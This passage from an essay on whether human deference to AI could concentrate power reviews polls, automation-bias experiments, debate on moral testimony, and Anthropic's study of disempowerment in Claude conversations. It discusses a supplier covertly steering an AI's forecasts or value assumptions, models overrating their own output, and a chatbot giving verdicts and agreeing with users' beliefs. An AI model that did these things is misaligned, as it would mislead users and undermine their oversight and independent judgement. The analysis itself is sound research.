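AI companies and their leaders also poll badly. YouGov polling found that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). A CNBC poll asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, and 69% said they did not trust Altman.

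These polls are strong evidence that people dislike the AI industry, but much weaker evidence that they think AI judges badly. Someone may be nervous about AI because they expect it to outperform them at work. None of the questions were about whether AI gives better answers than a person would.

People also seem able to trust a chatbot without trusting its maker. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. The gap may be partly due to wording, because the chatbot question was about acting in the participant's best interests and the company question was about doing "what is right". The gap still weakens Qureshi's objection that public distrust would stop the argument at the first step. Distrusting a company would protect people from being steered only if they kept it in mind while reading its chatbot's answers.

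Use has spread despite the distrust. In a global study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 66% of people used AI regularly and intentionally, while about half did not feel they understood it. Attitudes also differ greatly between countries. Staunstrup reports that trust remains high in China and in parts of Asia and Latin America, so the premise may hold in some countries but not others.

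### Belief and ability in late 2026

Some beliefs about AI that would have been exaggerated two years ago are now correct, such as the belief that it can solve mathematical problems that defeated human experts for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In May, another of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

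However, recent AI models fell short in a test of ordinary research work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

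A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. Good research also depends on choosing what to study and noticing what matters. These skills are harder to test and closer to what a council does when it sets a budget. Anyone who concluded from the theorems that AI must be an excellent policy adviser would be making the same inference as the participants in Biswas's experiment, on a larger scale.

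Benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, can mislead people in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. Asking the models to judge the work would not resolve this, because they tended to rate their own output above better human work.

In medicine, people have at times believed AI was superior without enough evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians. The review found that only a tiny fraction of those studies were designed in a way that could show this. Much of that evidence concerns older systems, so it does not show that today's systems are worse than doctors.

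In government, there is hardly any evidence on whether AI makes better decisions than elected representatives, and no recognised test for it. The 37% who think it could may turn out to be right about some decisions, such as when to resurface a road. But for decisions like the bypass, their confidence can't be based on a record of success.

People who formed their opinion of AI on older systems probably underestimate what it can do now. Someone who watched a chatbot fail at arithmetic in 2023 and gave up on it may still think AI is bad at mathematics. Biswas's participants adjusted their views too slowly even when they saw every correct answer, which people who have stopped using AI don't get to see. Because of the same slowness, people would keep trusting a system that had served them well even if its answers got worse or its controller began to change them.

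## What experiments show about following AI advice

The second premise of the argument is that people who think an AI system judges better than they do will usually defer to it. Some may not, as Altman showed when he said he would want a human doctor as well as ChatGPT. Psychologists have tested something close to this premise since the 1990s by giving people advice from a machine, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Responses to the wrong advice are the most informative, because a person who agrees with a correct answer may have worked it out for herself.

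### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it, and so repeat its errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when a councillor closes a safe bridge because the system reports a crack. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a real crack, because the system did not report it. Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission, which are easier to set up. Errors of omission may be just as useful to someone who controls the system, who could keep a question off the council's agenda by having the system leave it out of its reports.

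The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s and studied the bias with simulated cockpit tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on non-AI automated systems in aviation and task monitoring found both errors of omission, where people miss problems the system fails to flag, and errors of commission, where they follow its incorrect advice.

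Complacency is failing to watch a machine closely enough because it usually works. A pilot who stops checking the fuel gauge is complacent even if the fuel never runs low. Automation bias, by contrast, shows up in what people decide. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both by how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less of it to a machine that seems to be working.

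This account is an alternative to the second premise. A councillor who approves the system's draft unread may be short of time before a contentious planning meeting, and may not think the system is wiser than she is.

A system's good record can make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supplier that steered its system only once every few years would therefore do so when the councillors were least likely to notice.

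### When the AI's answer comes first

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. The study included 9,593 trials. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

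Most participants could open a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore the assistant.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the assistant opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all the experiments. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

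These percentages exaggerate the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give without help. Accuracy is a better guide:

| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Faulty advice therefore reduced participants' correct answers by about 14 in every 100 puzzles. They consulted the assistant on 53% of those puzzles. Assuming the assistant had no effect when they didn't open it, it changed their answer from right to wrong in about 27 of every 100 consultations. That is a large effect, but only about a third as large as the 79.8% figure suggests. Most of the people who repeated the AI's mistake would probably have made it anyway. Participants' average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, even though about half of its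 answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong.

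But pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without AI. On the one puzzle where the assistant was unavailable, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. With a faulty assistant, it rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and about 19 in the paid group. The paid group rejected much more bad advice, but its members would also have got more answers right on their own. Because Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, this experiment can't show which of them helped.

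Their participants had to give an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

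In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the groups with no money at stake, people with AI gave more answers but got fewer right (9.2% compared with 27.5%). Some of them must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out.

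Other groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, which works out at an average loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, for a loss of about 38 cents. Still, the money made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this to a 2000 finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy.

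Sensible reliance on a good tool could partly explain the result, because the participants did not know that the advice was usually wrong. The researchers reject this explanation because the advice was so often wrong. But chatbots know a lot about films, and the stronger models they tested often got five of the six questions right. Someone who has just received an answer from a usually reliable source has less reason to say "I don't know". The mistake resembles that of Biswas's participants, who carried their trust from one task to another.

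People may follow an AI even on questions where it is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When the preferred answer was wrong, accuracy did not clearly improve, and participants adopted the wrong answer more often than not. An organisation that sends only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer relies on that reviewer to catch these errors.

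### When people have already answered

Advice seems to have less influence on people who have already formed a view. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, nearly all qualified specialists, 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

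When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. This rose to 92% when the physician judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, and fell to 35% when at least one seemed to support it.

Those two percentages come from just 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers also relied on each physician's own judgement of the sources instead of assigning supportive sources at random, and a physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously.

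It was reasonable for physicians to treat a supportive source as a good sign. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought the source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they did not. Some of these physicians may have been persuaded by a guideline they read rather than deferring to the AI. That may be even more convenient for whoever controls the AI, because someone who can choose which guideline a doctor sees does not need the doctor to trust the AI itself.

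Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a lower rate of harmful changes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

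For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a councillor expects a road repair to cost $100,000, an AI system estimates $200,000 and she settles on $150,000, she has moved halfway to the AI's figure and given its advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3, which is less than they should give to a good independent adviser. In one study of cancer risk, family doctors gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimate almost as much influence as their own. Both groups of experts gave AI more weight than people usually give advice, but they did not simply copy it.

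Quiz teams were even more resistant. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams whose first answer was right switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. But when AI systems gave the same wrong answer, they misled the teams more than 10% of the time. Two systems from the same supplier may well make the same mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues studied people whose future jobs may include acting on such advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had been to university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI system then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer.

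In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice only, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had three more years to get used to AI.

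| Study | Participants | When they gave their own answer | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Adults solving puzzles | Not required before advice | 80% of consultations |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | Just before advice | 35% of cases where they had been right |
| Kahn and colleagues | Public | Just before advice | 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
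| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Just before advice | 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Two weeks before advice | About 7% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Quiz teams | Before advice | 1.7% of cases where they had been right |

The percentages have different denominators, and the tasks and people also differ, so the table can't show that answering first protects people. But that explanation is plausible. If it is right, the councillors in the fifth year, who see only the system's draft, are more like Shaw and Nave's participants than like the physicians.

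### Rejecting good advice

People also show algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this tendency in 2015. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people sometimes reject an algorithm they know to be more accurate, even when this costs them money, and experts are often more averse than others.

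The two findings are compatible because they depend on the circumstances. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites evidence that people's willingness to take AI advice varies with the subject. Seeing a machine fail can also make people less willing to trust it. A council might never again trust a budget system that once doubled everyone's water bill, even if the system made fewer mistakes than the treasurer.

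Distrusting AI can be as dangerous as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

They also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This number is probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their total for the public, 1,592, is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 easy rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions = 1,560). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If so, someone who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having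 rejected good advice.

Better evidence against automation bias comes from the public sector. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

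A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It suggests that people may use an algorithm's advice to support what they already think. A council that already wanted to close the library would welcome a draft that closed it, but might send back one that cut the councillors' allowances. A controller could push such a council further in directions it already favoured but would struggle to persuade it to reverse course.

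Interviews with officials have produced similar findings. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline public servants how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But people don't always notice when they are deferring, and officials may be reluctant to admit it to an interviewer.

Laboratory studies may also overstate the bias by recruiting people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had found automation bias with studies that had not. Many of the positive results came from online workers judging unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The physicians in Chanda's study are a partial exception.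 They were answering questions in their own field, though without a patient in front of them, and still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

### Belief or saved effort

None of these rates shows why people followed the advice. They may have thought the AI knew better, or just wanted to save themselves work. The second premise holds only if believing that the AI knows better makes a difference.

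The West Point study provides the clearest evidence against the idea that people who think well of AI are more likely to follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues asked participants about their general attitudes to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or sinister. After adjusting for other differences, they found that people with more favourable attitudes were no more likely to follow wrong advice. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on 870 rounds. A one-unit increase on the study's attitude scale could have changed the odds of following wrong advice by anything from a 14% decrease to a 35% increase.

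Shaw and Nave did find a link between trusting AI and following its wrong advice. In their first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following it. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, and people who have just relied on an AI may say they trust it in order to be consistent.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking about attitudes a week before the task. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Among the 1,230 who had taken the earlier survey, those who thought more favourably of AI and automation missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also changed more figures that were already correct.

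The same experiment also tested the effect of effort. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to find the correct ones. Those with the extra work flagged slightly fewer errors, which fits the idea that people were saving effort. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Belief and effort both seem to matter, and belief was the better predictor. But Beck and colleagues assigned the extra work at random and could only measure attitudes, so some other trait of the sceptics, such as a habit of careful reading, might explain their results.

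The West Point researchers also tested the effect of belief by randomly varying how they described the adviser. They told some participants that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still under way. Cadets switched their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The description made little difference among the public. So a cadet's general view of AI may do little to predict whether she follows wrong advice, but her belief about a particular adviser affects how often she switches her answer. This fits Biswas's finding that participants' estimates of one assistant's accuracy predicted how often they let it answer.

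This would explain much of the apparent conflict, and it would make opinion polls about AI a poor guide to who defers to what.

Participants switched almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Among the public, the rate was 11.1% for the human and 12.1% for the AI, and among cadets it was 6.1% and 6.5%. Together with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding, this suggests that much of what looks like deference to AI is deference to advice in general. This weakens the second premise, because belief in the special superiority of machines explains little of the behaviour in these studies. The conclusion about power is less affected, because a supplier that serves many towns gains influence even if each town trusts the supplier no more than it trusted its own treasurer.

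Saved effort cannot be the whole explanation either. In Marcoccia's last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, and they still copied it even though typing "I don't know" was no harder. In the earlier experiment, people with AI were also much more confident in their answers, so they seem to have believed what they copied. The researchers list three possible reasons, which are trust in the AI, a feeling that they had less to lose by committing to an answer, and fluent wording that suppresses doubt, but could not separate their effects.

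Based on current evidence, believing that a particular system is reliable probably makes people defer to it more. People also defer without any strong belief in the system when advice is readily available and checking it takes work.

### From short tasks to politics

Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The experiments leave out several things needed to describe how the phenomenon works in politics.

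Almost all of the tasks have a right answer, so researchers can tell when the advice was wrong, pay people for accuracy and tell them how they did. Pay and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants twice as likely to reject bad advice. Councillors deciding on the bypass get no such feedback. Voters give them an incentive, but voters reward decisions they like, which may not be the accurate ones.

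Checking is also harder when it requires understanding. Beck's participants caught 82% of the AI's errors when a digit was wrong, but only 31% when the figure broke a rule about what counts as a company's emissions. A supplier that wanted to influence a budget would be more likely to escape notice by assuming slightly lower library use over the next decade than by misprinting a number. Such an assumption looks more like a matter of definition than a typing error.

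Other features of politics make deference less likely than in an experiment. An online participant earns a few dollars, works alone and has no reason to dislike the advice. A councillor has opponents who will gain by showing that she approved a bad budget. Residents who use the library will read the library page of the draft even if she doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface, and elected officials are more accountable than online participants. Much public business attracts no opponents, though, such as setting the assumptions behind pension contributions.

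Most participants used an assistant for less than an hour, but councillors might use theirs for years. Over that time, they could catch it making mistakes and turn against it, or they could come to rely on it more as they see it be right and forget how to draw up a budget without it. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show which is more common.

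## Deference on moral and political questions

Almost all of the tasks in those experiments had a right answer, but public decisions also depend on values. Suppose the town's AI system forecasts that a bypass would cut traffic in the centre by a fifth, and the councillors believe it. They still have to decide whether quieter streets are worth the money and the loss of a wood, and they may disagree. If they also accept the system's opinion that the town ought to build the bypass, they have nothing left to decide. A controller who can steer the system's opinions about what ought to be done therefore has more power than one who can steer only its forecasts.

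In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Like many people, he feels that something is wrong with relying on it. He distinguishes several kinds of moral deference. In empirical moral deference, the adviser knows more facts, such as whether a certain animal can suffer. In derivative moral deference, the adviser works out what your own values imply, as when a priest weighs honesty against respect for parents on behalf of someone who believes in both. In foundational moral deference, you adopt a value you did not hold before. Howell finds the empirical kind unproblematic and the foundational kind the most troubling. Whoever controls an AI adviser would also gain more influence at each step from empirical to derivative to foundational deference.

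### A value judgement inside a forecast

People do not always know which kind of deference they are practicing. Suppose the council asks whether the bypass would be worth more than it costs. If the system replies that the bypass would bring $8.7 million in benefits and cost $10 million, this looks like a factual answer.

The system has forecast that the road will save drivers 50,000 hours a year for 30 years. To compare those hours with the cost, it has to put a price on an hour and choose a discount rate, which shrinks benefits that arrive later. If the yearly benefit is *B* and the discount rate is *r*, the total is:

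*B*/(1 + *r*) + *B*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *B*/(1 + *r*)³⁰

| Price of an hour | Total benefit at 3% | Total benefit at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | $13.7 million | $8.7 million |
| $20 | $19.6 million | $12.4 million |

The system used $14 and 7%. With the same traffic forecast, any of the other combinations would have favoured building the road. At 7%, an hour saved in the thirtieth year counts for about 13% of an hour saved today, and at 3% it counts for about 41%. The town's borrowing costs are a factual guide to the rate, but facts alone can't settle how much the council should care about residents thirty years from now, or whether a pensioner's hour should count for as much as a lawyer's.

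Councillors who accept the $8.7 million figure think they are deferring only on traffic, but they are also accepting a view of what the town owes its future residents. A human treasurer makes the same choices, often without mentioning them. The councillors could ask for the whole table, but only if they knew it existed. A supplier could also bias the figure through these choices without falsifying any forecast, so traffic counts taken after the road opened would not reveal the bias.

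### Whether to take moral views on trust

Philosophers have argued for two decades about moral testimony, or being told that something is right or wrong. They focus mainly on "pure" cases, where the hearer already knows the relevant facts and gets no reasons for the moral claim. The philosopher Sarah McGrath gave an example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A man thinks eating meat is fine, but his wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and becomes a vegetarian. This seems odd, though nobody would find it odd if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

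Pessimists think such deference is defective even when the source is reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, bases her case on moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in similar new cases. She gains these abilities through practice and usually can't get them by being told the answer. Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, so a shopkeeper who gives the correct change just because somebody told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth.

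A councillor who votes to keep the library because the system's output was that closure would be unfair has the same problem. She can't explain to a resident who wants lower taxes why closure would be unfair, and she won't know what to think next year when someone proposes halving the opening hours.

Howell thinks the problem with moral deference lies in a person's character, because a moral belief taken on trust may come without the feelings and motives that normally go with it. Someone could know that she ought to help the needy and feel no urge to do it. Hills replies that this can also happen to people who reach the belief by themselves, and that taking a belief on trust could be a first step towards a better character.

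McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that she sees nothing wrong with moral deference in principle, although writers often list her among the pessimists. If moral questions have objective answers, some people are probably better at finding them. She is particularly worried about how to identify those people, since checking an adviser's record on moral questions seems to require already knowing the right answers. Howell responds that you can test an adviser on questions you can judge and then rely on it for others. That is reasonable up to a point, but it means extending trust from one kind of question to another. Biswas's participants did this with an assistant whose accuracy varied widely between tasks.

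David Enoch gives the best reply to the pessimists. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to a moral expert. A councillor who insists on her own judgement when her adviser's is fairer is like the doctor who overrules a more accurate AI. She may gain moral understanding, but her extra mistakes harm other people. Hills herself accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

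Enoch's reply is convincing for one person with an adviser she has good reason to trust, but less convincing for a whole society. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that the other pessimists focus too much on individuals. In her view, Western societies expect every adult to help guide the community, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They leave physics to physicists because that is the best way to get physics right, but they consult everybody on moral questions because no person or small group can take in every perspective and a trusted authority might turn out to be selfish. Fileva therefore treats moral deference as "guilty until proven innocent", though she allows it when the stakes are high and deferring is the best way to find the truth. She also notes that some religious and traditional communities are much more accepting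 of moral deference.

This version of pessimism bears most directly on power. If five hundred councils deferred to the same system on moral questions, one set of moral judgements would replace five hundred. If that set were wrong, or if the supplier altered it, fewer people would be able to notice. Howell calls manipulation "a bit of a red herring", because deference seems odd even if a brain scanner could prove the adviser sincere. He is probably right about why deference seems odd, but a controller's power depends on being able to manipulate the answer.

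*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of why deferring on moral questions seems odd. People generally regard one another as roughly equal judges of right and wrong, and it is strange to drop your own view for that of an equal. If this is correct, people's reluctance to defer would weaken once they believed that an AI system was a better moral judge than they are, so it may not protect them from AI for long.

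### How people rate AI's moral advice

There is some evidence that people already think highly of AI's moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured perceived moral expertise, which could lead to deference, but people who rated the advice highly may have been persuaded by its reasons rather than deferring to its source.

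An earlier paper, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), did measure influence, using the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants' judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. The inconsistency was found in an early chatbot, but people may still react to such advice in the same way. However, they are probably easier to sway on a dilemma they rarely think about than on their own town's taxes.

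### Conversations with Claude

Neither experiment shows what people do with their own problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Claude models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

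Severe cases were rare. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the research:

| What the researchers looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

In the value-judgement category, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive. Claude gave a definite verdict, and users seldom pushed back. Anthropic stresses that these users asked for the verdicts and gave up their own judgement voluntarily, so they were not passive victims of manipulation.

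Authority projection means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Of everything in the study, it is the closest to perceived superiority. In moderate cases, users regularly placed Claude's judgement above their own, with remarks such as "you know better than me". In severe cases they submitted to Claude outright, and some addressed it as "Master". At 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, one in 3,900 would be about 26,000 a day.

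That rate is probably an overestimate. When the researchers grouped the conversations flagged for authority projection, the most common role for Claude was expert or mentor, but in the next most common group the roles were reversed, and users made Claude call them master. Some of the other groups were role-play. Still, the more users treated Claude as an authority, the more often their conversations contained signs that they had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

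Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, the share fell below average, often because they regretted what they had done. It stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models only to win users' approval could therefore encourage this kind of reliance without intending to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

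The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been released shortly before, but the rise took months and the researchers do not know what caused it. Users moved towards riskier topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer simple mistakes to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of those they rated.

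Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deference is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. By the researchers' definition, a person loses power only if deference leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values. Judging whether deference gives power to those who control AI requires a different test. A council could defer for years to a system that matched its values perfectly without losing power by Sharma's definition, but the supplier could still change the system.

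### From private advice to politics

Most of this evidence concerns private life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with roughly 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Many of the users were in distress. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband is in a very different position from a councillor who can consult a treasurer and faces an election next year.

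People may also be less willing to defer to AI on political questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deference seems more suspicious the more central a subject is to someone's identity, as politics and religion often are. This fits the survey finding that very few people want AI to make community decisions for them. Such reluctance would give little protection against the bypass, though, because hardly anyone sees something like the choice of a discount rate as part of their identity.

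Private and political matters overlap in the data. Society and culture had about the same rate as healthcare, and in Anthropic's charts, legal and government topics were at about 3%. One group of severe cases included both verdicts on public figures and institutions and quarrels between neighbours. Sharma and colleagues also illustrate their definition with a political example, in which a busy resident asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment does not reflect what the resident thinks. If hundreds of residents did this, officials would mistake the AI's priorities for the town's.

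The low rates are also weak evidence that officials rarely defer. The study could detect authority projection only when users expressed it in words, and it excluded purely technical uses. If a clerk pasted in last year's budget, asked for a new one and sent it to the council unchanged, the exchange would probably look like ordinary office work.

A bigger problem for the inference is that Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. This can seriously harm users, but it is not much use to a controller, because a system that agrees with everyone pushes people in different directions. To move a whole population one way, a controller would have to give many people answers they did not want, and the approval ratings in this study can't show whether those people would keep deferring to the AI.

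## When people accept a decision-maker as legitimate

The councillors may defer to their budget system, but residents have to live with the budget whatever they think of the system. Whether the councillors' deference becomes authority, as the third premise holds, depends partly on legitimacy, which can mean either the right to rule (the normative sense) or people's belief that a ruler has that right (the descriptive sense). A mayor who secretly rigged an election lacks the right to rule, but residents may still believe the mayor has it.

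A controller can benefit from the belief even if it is mistaken, so the descriptive sense of legitimacy matters more for the argument about power. But arguments also influence what people believe, so it also matters whether a decision-maker's better knowledge is a good reason to obey it.

### Weber's three grounds of accepted rule

Early in the twentieth century, Max Weber described three grounds on which people accept rule as legitimate and obey even when nobody is forcing them. Traditional authority rests on long custom, as with a hereditary king. Charismatic authority rests on belief in a person's extraordinary gifts, as with a prophet. Legal-rational authority rests on belief in a set of rules and in the right of people appointed under them to give orders, as with a tax inspector.

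Superior knowledge is not on Weber's list of grounds for legitimacy. Legal authority comes closest, because Weber thought that bureaucracies rule largely through knowledge. But while the state hires a tax inspector for her knowledge, people have to pay because the law empowers her to bill them. An accountant who knows more tax law than she does still can't send anyone a tax bill, because he lacks that legal power.

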